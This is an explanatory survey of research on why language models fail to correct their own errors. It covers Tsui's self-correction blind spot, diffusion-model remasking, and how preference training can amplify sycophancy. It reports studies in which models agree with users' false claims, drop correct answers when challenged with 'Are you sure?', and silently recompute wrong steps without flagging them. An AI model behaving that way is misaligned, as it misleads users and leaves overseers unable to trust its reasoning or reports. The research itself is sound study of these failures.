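The new loss did best on both, but the margins are about as large as the uncertainty. It also did better than the two alternatives in a third test, on addition and subtraction in different number bases. Its advantage there was small when no errors were inserted, because the model had no examples from which to learn the backspace. Next-token training also improved on that test when the inserted errors included many plausible wrong digits. The loss seems to help only when the training text includes errors and their removal.

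Cundy and Ermon also inserted wrong digits into the first four test answers. The model deleted the wrong digits every time. They count three of its four final answers as correct, but only two of the answers they print are correct.

A backspace deletes the error from the model's context, whereas writing "Wait" leaves it there. After deleting 398, the model can't go on to treat it as evidence. This removes one possible cause of snowballing errors, although the model still has to notice the mistake.

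### Models that don't write from left to right

LeCun blames autoregressive generation itself, so models that generate text differently are a natural test of his argument. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. During training, a random share of the tokens in a text is blanked out, and the model learns to restore them. Because it can use the tokens on both sides of a position, it might seem well suited to fixing mistakes.

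With the usual generation method, a masked diffusion model can't fix its mistakes. *Finish First, Perfect Later* (2025) points out that two leading models of this kind, LLaDA and Dream, never change a token once they have accepted it, so an early mistake stays and affects later rounds. To allow revision, the generation procedure can turn some accepted tokens back into blanks, which researchers call remasking, or it can let the model replace accepted tokens directly.

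Allowing a model to change its tokens is also not enough to make it correct them. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) removed the freeze from the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA and found that the model kept its own wrong tokens 70.1% of the time and replaced them with the right ones 9.2% of the time. This resembles the failure of left-to-right models to revise, even though LLaDA can see the whole text and, without the freeze, change any part of it.

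The likely reason is the training loss, which scores a model's predictions only at blank positions. The model therefore learns to fill in missing words but gets no direct training in judging whether a word already present is wrong. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on short Python programs in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*. They replaced between one and five tokens of a correct program with others of the same kind, such as `<` with `>`, and kept only the altered programs that failed their tests. A diffusion model then blanked every token it gave a probability of 0.9 or less and filled in the blanks.

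Without extra training, base models corrected many of these injected errors. When one token was wrong, Dream-7B repaired 77.6% of programs in a single pass, LLaDA-8B repaired 55.2%, and the much smaller Open-dCoder repaired 14.3%. But the models were poor at locating the error, since the token they were least confident in was the injected error in only 9% to 18% of cases. Dream repaired fewer programs after four passes (73.2%) than after one, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to remasking that overwrote correct tokens and left errors in place.

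They then changed the loss. Besides blanking some tokens, they replaced a tenth of the visible ones with random wrong tokens and trained the model to predict the originals there too:

$$L = L_{\text{blank}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} -\log p(x_i \mid z)$$

$L_{\text{blank}}$ is the usual loss, $N$ is the set of replaced tokens, $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$, $z$ is the altered text, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. Two copies of LLaDA-8B received the same amount of fine-tuning on the same code, one with the usual loss and the other with the new loss. The table gives percentages for programs with one wrong token.

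| LLaDA-8B | Wrong token ranked least likely | Repaired after one pass | Repaired after four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 16.5 | 55.1 | 59.5 |
| Usual loss | 15.2 | 60.0 | 60.9 |
| New loss | 60.8 | 72.5 | 62.3 |

The new loss made the model about four times as good at locating the error. The drop after four passes is mostly a scoring problem, because the model learned to write a formatting mark that made the scoring program read some answers as empty.

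This fine-tuning used LoRA, which had failed in Ye and colleagues' experiment, but the two tasks require different abilities. A diffusion model can already fill in blanks, so once it has located a wrong token, it can usually repair it. In Ye and colleagues' problems, the model often had the information to detect a mistake but had not learned to continue after one.

Random replacements are easier to spot than a model's own errors. When Zhang and colleagues drew the wrong tokens from the model's five most likely choices, the new loss still helped, but its advantage in ranking the wrong token first fell by about half. Neither loss helped on whole programs that the models had written incorrectly. Those programs typically differed from the reference solution in 59 tokens, and a method that replaces tokens one for one can't add or remove a line.

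Zhang and colleagues also compared diffusion models with a left-to-right model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1-nano repaired 79.0% of the programs by writing out edits and 80.2% by rewriting the whole function, while the diffusion model Dream repaired 77.6%. The diffusion models needed far fewer sequential steps but were no more accurate. The comparison was not controlled, since the models differ in training and probably in size.

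Results on free generation also don't favor diffusion. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives scores of 0.04 for plain masked diffusion, 0.66 for diffusion with remasking and many rounds, and 0.76 for left-to-right generation, where higher is better. Remasking greatly improves diffusion models, but they still score below left-to-right models.

Diffusion models are an imperfect test of LeCun's argument for two other reasons. Dream and Open-dCoder began as left-to-right models, which their developers converted to diffusion models with further training. LLaDA did not begin that way, but *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) found that it still fills in its blanks mostly from left to right. Human text is easiest to predict in that order, and LLaDA accepts its most confident predictions first.

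Other work on diffusion models mostly agrees that models have to be trained to correct themselves. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) notes that remasking tokens at random gives a model no way to tell which ones are wrong. In *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), models trained both to fill in blanks and to correct errors did better than models given twice as much ordinary training, so more training alone does not explain the gain. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) describes training in which a model replaces a wrong token directly, without blanking it first. An exception is *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), which tries to use tendencies that pretrained models of text and images already have.

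Some of the missing information is present inside diffusion models, as it was in Ye and colleagues' models. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell working programs from failing ones in six diffusion models for code. Given a working and a failing program for the same problem, the probes ranked the working one higher about 68% to 82% of the time, depending on the model (chance is 50%). They did better than chance even when the programs differed only by one small change, such as `<` for `<=`.

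The signal did not help the models write better code. One of them, DiffuCoder, solved 43.3% of problems unaided and 38.8% when Miglani and colleagues shifted its internal states toward those of working programs. Shifting them in the opposite direction cut the figure to 29.8%. A general sign that a program is wrong doesn't indicate which line to change or how. Miglani and colleagues also found readable signals in left-to-right models, so diffusion models have no clear advantage in detection either.

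### Rewarding reasoning during pretraining

Researchers have also tried to bring reasoning into pretraining on ordinary documents. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, a model writes out its reasoning before it predicts the next token, and it earns a reward if the prediction matches the text. The reasoning can include self-correction, and as with checkable answers, the reward doesn't penalize mistakes the model corrects. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses a similar method but has the model predict the next segment of text instead of a single token.

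*RLP* (2025) gives a more graded reward for a piece of reasoning $c$, based on how much it improves the prediction of the next token $x_t$:

$$r = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, c) - \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. If reasoning raises the probability of 408 from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is about 0.59. If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. This training raised the average performance of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on eight math and science tests by 19%.

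That gain is promising, but the model may have scored higher by making fewer errors rather than by correcting more of them. To show an effect on revision, researchers would need to count how many of its own errors the model corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones, both before and after the new training.

Unlike ordinary pretraining, these methods give a model practice at continuing from its own reasoning, including its mistakes. But all three rewards measure agreement with the document, whether or not the document is correct. If a textbook misprints 17 × 24 as 398, they reward reasoning that leads the model to expect 398.

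## Why models correct a user's error but not their own

If a user sends a model the pencil problem with a worked solution that gives 17 × 24 as 398, the model will probably point out the mistake, but it probably won't correct the same mistake in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, named this difference the self-correction blind spot and attributed it to post-training, mainly to fine-tuning data that contains almost no corrections.

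### Measuring the blind spot

Tsui put each error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues a reply that begins with the wrong solution. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong solution, and the model writes a new reply. The wording is identical, and only the markers that separate the speakers move. A model that corrects the error in the user's message evidently knows how to correct it, so its failure to correct the same error in its own reply must have another cause.

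The errors came from three sets. One has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1. Another has 1,313 GSM8K problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 added to a correct solution. The third has 448 harder math problems with real mistakes made by a language model other than the one being tested.

The blind spot is the relative shortfall in correcting errors in the model's own turn:

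$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in own turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user's turn})}$$

Here $P(\text{correct})$ is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. One version of Llama-3.1-8B did so on 36.3% of GSM8K problems when the error was in its own turn and 55.6% when it was in the user's. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. A value of zero means the position of the error makes no difference, and a negative value means the model does better with errors in its own turn.

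Tsui tested 14 instruction-tuned models with downloadable weights, none of them running in a reasoning mode. Their blind spots averaged 64.5%. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers, including results with a correction marker added to the end of the model's own wrong text.

| Condition | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in own turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
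| Error in own turn, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| Error in own turn, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Error in own turn, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Error in user's turn | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

The blind spot varies widely between models, although Tsui describes it as consistent across model families and sizes. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%. On the harder math, the blind spot ranged from about 32% for Llama-3.3-70B to 97% for Mistral Small. All these models learned by next-token prediction, so that objective alone can't explain why they differ so much.

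The blind spot also appeared outside math. Tsui tested Qwen3-14B on errors in tracking objects as they change places, taken from Tyen and colleagues' collection. The model corrected 99.6% of the errors when they appeared in the user's turn and 9.6% when they appeared in its own.

Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, corrected 65.5% of the GSM8K errors in its own turn but only 42.7% of the trivial ones. It corrected almost all of both kinds when they came from a user, so it can recognize that 1 + 1 is not 3. A more likely explanation is that "The answer is 3" looks like a finished reply, so the model stops there.

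This points to a weakness in the comparison. A user who sends a question with an attempted solution is implicitly asking for a comment, so the model has to write something. It may then solve the problem from scratch and get the right answer without examining the user's solution. When the error is in the model's own turn, the model can end the turn, as it does in Tsui's 1 + 1 example. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation, and so claims only an effect of "conversational role".

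### What "Wait" changes

Adding "Wait" after the model's wrong text reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. On the trivial questions, the models then did slightly better than when the error was the user's. So in most of these cases, the models could correct the error but had not done so.

It is less clear why "Wait" works. It stops the model from ending its turn, and it also suggests that something is wrong. Tsui's comparison can't separate these two effects because it includes only words that suggest an objection. Testing a neutral word that only kept the reply going would have helped. Every solution was wrong, as in the tests of "Wait" on base models, so the results also don't show how many right answers the word would turn wrong.

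Reasoning models often write "Wait" on their own. After an error in its own turn on a GSM8K problem, QwQ-32B began its continuation with the word 72.5% of the time. Tsui found that these models have a small or even negative blind spot, and suggests that this is partly because they trained on sequences of errors and corrections.

The Qwen3 models complicate that explanation. Users can turn the models' thinking on or off without changing the weights. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own turn with thinking off, 79.3% with thinking off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with thinking on. Its training had included long reasoning, but it seldom corrected itself when it was supposed to answer directly. Tsui's explanation is that the chat template, which marks turns and modes, leads the model to produce two different kinds of text. This fits the earlier point that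 a model can learn a different rate of self-correction for each kind of text.

### Correction markers in fine-tuning data

Tsui counted correction markers in public post-training datasets. In five datasets of ordinary assistant responses, the median example had none, and 95% of examples had at most one. Two datasets written by reasoning models, Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3, had medians of 30 and 170. On the GSM8K problems, the models wrote 179.5% more correction markers in response to a user's error than after the same error in their own turn.

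These counts are suggestive but weak evidence. They are totals per example, so reasoning traces may score higher partly because they are much longer than ordinary answers. Words such as "But" and "However" have many uses besides correcting a mistake. Tsui also doesn't show that any of the 14 models trained on these datasets. Most importantly, the count leaves out pretraining text. If published documents contain corrections just as rarely, we can't tell from the shortage in fine-tuning data which stage is responsible.

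### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

Tsui ran a more direct test by changing the training data. Tsui used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, for two epochs on 5,306 short examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | User's errors corrected: before | After | Own-turn errors corrected: before | After | Blind spot: before | After |
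|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7 | 67.8 | 13.6 | 61.9 | 82.9 | 8.8 |
| GSM8K | 65.2 | 55.6 | 1.9 | 36.3 | 97.1 | 34.7 |
| Harder math | 18.1 | 29.5 | 2.0 | 23.2 | 88.9 | 21.2 |

Overall, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the trivial questions and GSM8K, part of the reduction comes from the model getting worse at correcting users. If it had still corrected 65.2% of the user's errors on GSM8K, its blind spot there would have been 44% instead of 35%. But the model also got much better at correcting its own errors, with its correction rate rising from 1.9% to 36.3%.

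More than 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more math. Tsui also reports that the error-correction content accounts for a large share of the effect. Its contribution is hard to isolate because the remaining text still rules out wrong options one by one, which is a little like making mistakes and correcting them.

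In Ye and colleagues' experiment, LoRA almost completely failed to teach self-correction, even though it used far more training text than the Llama experiment. Their models had not been trained on any corrections before fine-tuning, whereas Llama's pretraining text almost certainly contained some. A small amount of training may therefore have been enough to bring out an ability Llama already had.

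Tsui also tested models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning traces. The smaller one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, started from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the two differ only in their post-training. Its blind spot on GSM8K was 13.4%, compared with 97.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

This is the best evidence that post-training determines how large the blind spot is. Tsui didn't test the base model that both models were built on, so it's unclear whether ordinary instruction tuning created the blind spot or reasoning traces removed one that was already there. Even with the reasoning traces, the DeepSeek model still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

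### A signal for who is speaking

To see what changes inside a model, Tsui compared the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of each error. The token is the same in both conditions, but the model's state differs because the surrounding speaker markers differ. Averaging the difference over $N$ errors gives what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction:

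$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{\text{own}}^{(i)} - h_{\text{user}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Tsui then added $\alpha d$ to the state $h$ at that token, in one layer of the network. A negative $\alpha$ moves $h$ toward the state the model has when the error is in the user's message. The table gives the percentage of errors corrected.

| Model and test | Own turn | Own turn, $\alpha = -3$ | Own turn, $\alpha = -5$ | User's turn |
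|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trivial questions | 13.6 | 48.6 | 27.3 | 79.7 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 1.9 | 25.8 | 31.4 | 65.2 |
| Llama, harder math | 2.0 | 13.4 | 12.3 | 18.1 |
| Qwen, trivial questions | 55.9 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 19.0 | 31.4 | 60.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen, harder math | 14.1 | 20.5 | 26.6 | 57.6 |

At $\alpha = -3$, the direction did significantly better than a random direction of the same size in every case except Qwen on trivial questions, where there was little room to improve. The direction came from the GSM8K errors alone, so its effect on the other sets suggests that it carries information about the speaker rather than the kind of problem. Changing one token's state in one layer recovered a good part of the missing corrections, though usually far from all of them.

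At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before it made the correction, as if its own text were a user's message that needed a reply. The direction may therefore work partly by making the model start a new turn.

"Wait" seems to work differently. Tsui measured how far the word moves the model's state along $d$ and found a shift equivalent to an $\alpha$ of only −0.09 in Llama and −0.01 in Qwen, compared with the −3 or −5 used for steering. Yet both models corrected many more errors after "Wait". Tsui suggests that the word triggers an association learned in pretraining, where "wait" often comes before someone reconsiders. The measurement covers only one layer, so "Wait" could still affect the role signal in other layers. If Tsui is right, though, the ability that "Wait" brings out comes from pretraining, and instruction tuning left it intact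 but mostly unused.

### Moving a claim out of the model's thoughts

*The Self-Correction Illusion* examines the same asymmetry in agents, here meaning models that work on a task over several turns and keep their reasoning in blocks labeled as thoughts. The experimenters added a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, to a model's thoughts, then asked the model to check its reasoning and to name and correct any wrong intermediate result.

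In four other conditions, the researchers first repeated the claim, character for character, outside the model's thoughts: as a user's message, as a user's message beginning with "Wait,", as a calculator's output, or in a block labeled "memory" in a system message, which normally carries the developer's instructions. They tried 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each.

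The outcome was how often the model explicitly said the claim was wrong. At least one of the new labels raised this rate significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations, or nine after a correction for the number of comparisons. The significant gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. On logic puzzles, for example, Llama-3.3-70B flagged none of the errors in its own thoughts but 93.3% of the same errors when they appeared in a user's message. In the two combinations without a significant gain, the models already flagged at least two thirds of the errors in their own thoughts.

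These gains are not gains in accuracy, as the next table shows for the arithmetic problems.

| Where the claim was repeated | Qwen2.5-72B: error flagged | Qwen2.5-72B: final answer right | Llama-3.3-70B: error flagged | Llama-3.3-70B: final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| User's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| User's message with "Wait," | 40.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
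| Calculator output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Memory block | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the differences in final accuracy was statistically significant. Without relabeling, both models usually reached the right answer but rarely mentioned the error. They recomputed 5 × 16 as 80 and went on without comment. This is a successful self-correction for someone who only wants the answer, but a problem for anyone who relies on the written reasoning, which contains both 96 and 80 with no indication of which is wrong.

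The experimenters also kept only the problems on which the model hadn't corrected the error before anyone asked it to audit its reasoning, so the gains don't show how often relabeling would help in ordinary use.

A control experiment with Qwen2.5-72B mostly rules out the possibility that the gains came from repetition drawing attention to the claim, rather than from the label. Repeating the claim inside the model's thoughts raised the flagging rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%, compared with 70.0% for the memory block. General warnings didn't help much either, and one saying that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

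Other controls weaken the paper's claim that the role label explains the effect. Putting square brackets around the repeated claim raised the flagging rate to 33.3%. Putting it in a system message under a nonsense label gave 30.0%, so the system role did no better than brackets. The label "retrieved" gave 63.3%, nearly as much as "memory". Models seem to flag the claim most often when the text presents it as a separate item with a source.

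*The Self-Correction Illusion* attributes models' failure to correct their own errors to a lack of addressability, the ability to treat a claim as a distinct object to name and reject. It suggests that instruction tuning gives models plenty of practice responding to other people's messages but little responding to their own thoughts. When asked to audit its reasoning, such a model solves the problem again instead. This explanation is plausible, but all nine models in the main experiments were post-trained, so the results can't show whether the habit began in pretraining or post-training.

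In another test, the source of a wrong claim did affect whether the model accepted it. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, it adopted the wrong claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from a user, a calculator or the memory block. The 83% is hard to reconcile with the table, where 76.7% of answers were right even though the wrong claim was also in the model's thoughts. The problems were selected differently and the prompts differed, which may be why. The prompt also affected how often the model adopted outside claims. Adding a sentence that told it to treat the memory as true raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

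If the blind spot depends on how a conversation labels the error, changing the label is a simple remedy. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a fresh session, where the work appears as outside material. The paper bases this proposal on Tsui's finding but doesn't directly measure whether the fresh session removes the blind spot.

### Whether the fine-tuning data is to blame

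Tsui's main experiment uses injected errors, and the blind spot may matter less for errors that models actually make. To check this, Tsui took wrong solutions from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and showed each model its own as if a user had sent them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the source. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which corrected 65.2% of a user's injected errors on GSM8K, corrected 9.9% of its own errors in one collection of math problems. Many of those problems were harder, but even without the olympiad-level sets it corrected only 12.4%.

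Tsui couldn't calculate a blind spot for these errors because the collections contain only errors that the models had left uncorrected, so the own-turn rate is zero by construction. Tsui takes the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of these corrections may not result from the change of speaker, since a fresh attempt at a failed problem sometimes succeeds. About nine in ten of the errors remained uncorrected after the change. For small models on hard problems, lack of ability may explain more of the failures than the blind spot does, although Tsui notes that a model can also fail to correct a user despite having the knowledge to do so.

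The fine-tuning result has a different limitation. Training on corrections reduces the blind spot, but that doesn't necessarily show where the blind spot came from. For example, full fine-tuning on retry data gave Ye and colleagues' models an ability they had not learned from their pretraining text. Llama's fine-tuning could likewise have repaired a habit that came from pretraining.

Pretraining might well teach models to correct other people's errors but not their own. If most corrections in the pretraining text come from someone other than the person who made the error, as in forum threads, a good next-token predictor would learn to expect corrections mainly when the speaker changes. Instruction-tuned models would then inherit this blind spot, and the error-free examples used in tuning might make it larger.

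Post-training could also cause the blind spot for reasons other than a lack of corrections. It teaches a model to end its turn once it has given an answer, which a base model does not reliably do. According to nostalgebraist, it also makes a model trust the supposed author of its text more, so the model may come to treat the assistant as the expert and the user as less reliable. But trust can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B flagged a wrong multiplication result more often when it seemed to come from a calculator than when it appeared in the model's own thoughts.

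To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure the blind spot in base models, which neither Tsui nor *The Self-Correction Illusion* did. The experiments with OLMo-2 showed that base models can overcome errors in a solution they are continuing, but did not test the same errors in another speaker's message. Since base models don't reliably follow a chat format, the test could use a written dialogue between two named people. If a base model corrected both speakers' errors about equally often, and the same model after instruction tuning corrected mainly the user's, that would be strong evidence that the blind spot comes from post-training. If the base model already corrected mainly the other speaker's errors, the blind spot would have begun in pretraining.

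## How preference training can reward confidence and agreement

Fine-tuning on error-free answers may discourage correction by leaving it out of the examples. Preference training could discourage it more directly, by giving higher scores to responses that sound confident or agree with the user. This could lead a model to leave its own mistakes uncorrected, because an answer without a visible correction looks better, and to abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

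### From scores to behavior

RLHF, as described earlier, maximizes the average reward $r$ minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the model's divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, the best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. Any other model scores lower on the training objective, by $\beta$ times its divergence from the resulting model.

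Suppose a user wrongly insists that the shop sold 368 pencils, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. The odds of agreement are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If agreeing earns one more unit of reward than correcting, and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds would rise to 1.85, so the model would agree 65% of the time. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.25$, it would agree 93% of the time.

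The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before preference training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward at $\beta = 0.5$ would raise this to 7%, and a response with zero probability would stay at zero. In this idealized picture, preference training amplifies tendencies that earlier stages supplied, so even a large increase during preference training doesn't show that the tendency began there.

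The same formula applies to corrections. Suppose the model answers the pencil problem in the three ways shown below, and $\beta$ is again 0.5. Raters give 1 to a tidy answer that looks right and 0.5 to a right answer with a visible correction. They give the wrong answer 0 if they check the multiplication and 1 if they don't.

| Response | Before training | After, if raters miss the error | After, if raters catch it |
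|---|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | 60% | 62% | 90% |
| Writes 398, then corrects it and answers 378 | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Writes 398 and answers 368 | 35% | 36% | 7% |

Before training, the model corrects 12.5% of the responses in which it makes the error of writing 398. This share falls to 5% if the raters miss the error and rises to 28% if they catch it. The total number of visible corrections falls in both cases, because even careful raters prefer answers that never contained an error. A drop in that number after preference training would therefore not, alone, show that training had damaged self-correction.

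### When agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to work out when training makes a model agree more with users who are wrong. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over those responses and $m_0$ the same average over the responses that correct the user. Training then changes the rate of agreement by

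$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$ and decreases if it is smaller. The change is small when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, so a model that already almost always corrects the user will change little.

When the penalty is strong, whether training increases agreement depends on which kind of response has the higher average reward. When the penalty is weak, a few exceptional responses can matter more than the average, because the exponential gives high rewards so much weight. Suppose every agreeing response earns 1, while 5% of corrections earn 3 and the rest earn 0. Agreement then has a much higher average reward. If 20% of responses agree before training, that share rises to 26% at $\beta = 1$ but falls to 8% at $\beta = 0.5$, where the few high-reward corrections get much more weight. Rare but very persuasive agreeing responses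 could have the opposite effect.

Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward back to the raters. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap between an agreeing response and a correcting one equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. A gap of one unit means that raters choose agreement about 73% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the gap is 0.41, which still raises agreement from 20% to 36% at $\beta = 0.5$, and to 94% at $\beta = 0.1$.

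Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have such a gap. They used factual questions in which the user pressured the model, either by suggesting an answer or by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave a correction, then scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

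Shapira and colleagues sampled several responses from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more samples, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favored it and less common on the others. A model trained with RLHF also agreed more often than the fine-tuned model it came from.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the theory. Even at that rate, correcting responses received higher rewards on most prompts, and the figure may be too high. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they also differed in style, and the reward models may have given higher scores to the more encouraging tone. The paper's list of prompts also includes a template in which the user suggests the *correct* answer. If the figure includes those prompts, some of the agreement counted as a fault was correct.

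The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the worked example, $\lambda$ is one unit, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and leaves agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model the least of all the ways to stop agreement from growing. They didn't train a model with it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know that the user is wrong. It only prevents an increase, so a model that was too agreeable before preference training would remain so.

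### Whether raters prefer agreement

The best-known evidence about raters comes from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to predict from those features which response the human rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful responses.

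A second experiment tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with replies that corrected the user. The reward model scored agreement higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This comparison favored agreement, because the agreeing replies were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the corrections didn't say why the user was wrong. When the correction did include an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

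Sharma and colleagues also found that, during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what the user liked and repeated the user's mistakes. Both behaviors were already present when reinforcement learning began, so the researchers thought pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. But using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. These mixed results are consistent with the theory, since whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the prompts and the starting model as well as the reward.

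These models are now three years old, and a recent study from Meta suggests that the raters' bias is weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They took three preference datasets, including the HH-RLHF dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, and had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response endorsed it. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

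| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favored agreement mostly when it was warranted. The clearest exception is Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers to their own questions. They preferred agreement most strongly when they had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.

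Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. This seems fair about the raters, but a weak preference among raters could still have a strong effect on the model. Excluding ties, the preferred response in HH-RLHF was the more agreeable one 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% in the earlier example, which could raise agreement a little or a great deal, depending on $\beta$. A reward model may also learn a cruder rule than the raters followed. If most users in the data are right, agreement correlates with quality, and the reward model may still reward agreement when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't train models on the data to test it.

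Agreeing with a claim in the first message is also different from abandoning an answer under pressure. Sharma and colleagues tested for abandoned answers by challenging five assistants with "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had already been through post-training, so the test couldn't show whether the habit came from pretraining or post-training. That would require measurements at successive training checkpoints.

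### Stated confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to an answer or a number it states in its text. Pretraining favors calibrated probabilities because the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency, as the earlier calculation with $q$ and $c$ showed.

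Preference training can make a model more confident without making its favored answers more accurate. Suppose a model gives 378 a probability of 70% and 368 a probability of 30%, and its favorite answer on problems like this is right 70% of the time. If raters find the favorite more plausible and it earns one more unit of reward than the alternative, its probability rises to about 95% at $\beta = 0.5$, but the favorite is still right only 70% of the time. The model is also less likely to reach a different answer when it tries the problem again, so some of its mistakes become harder to correct.

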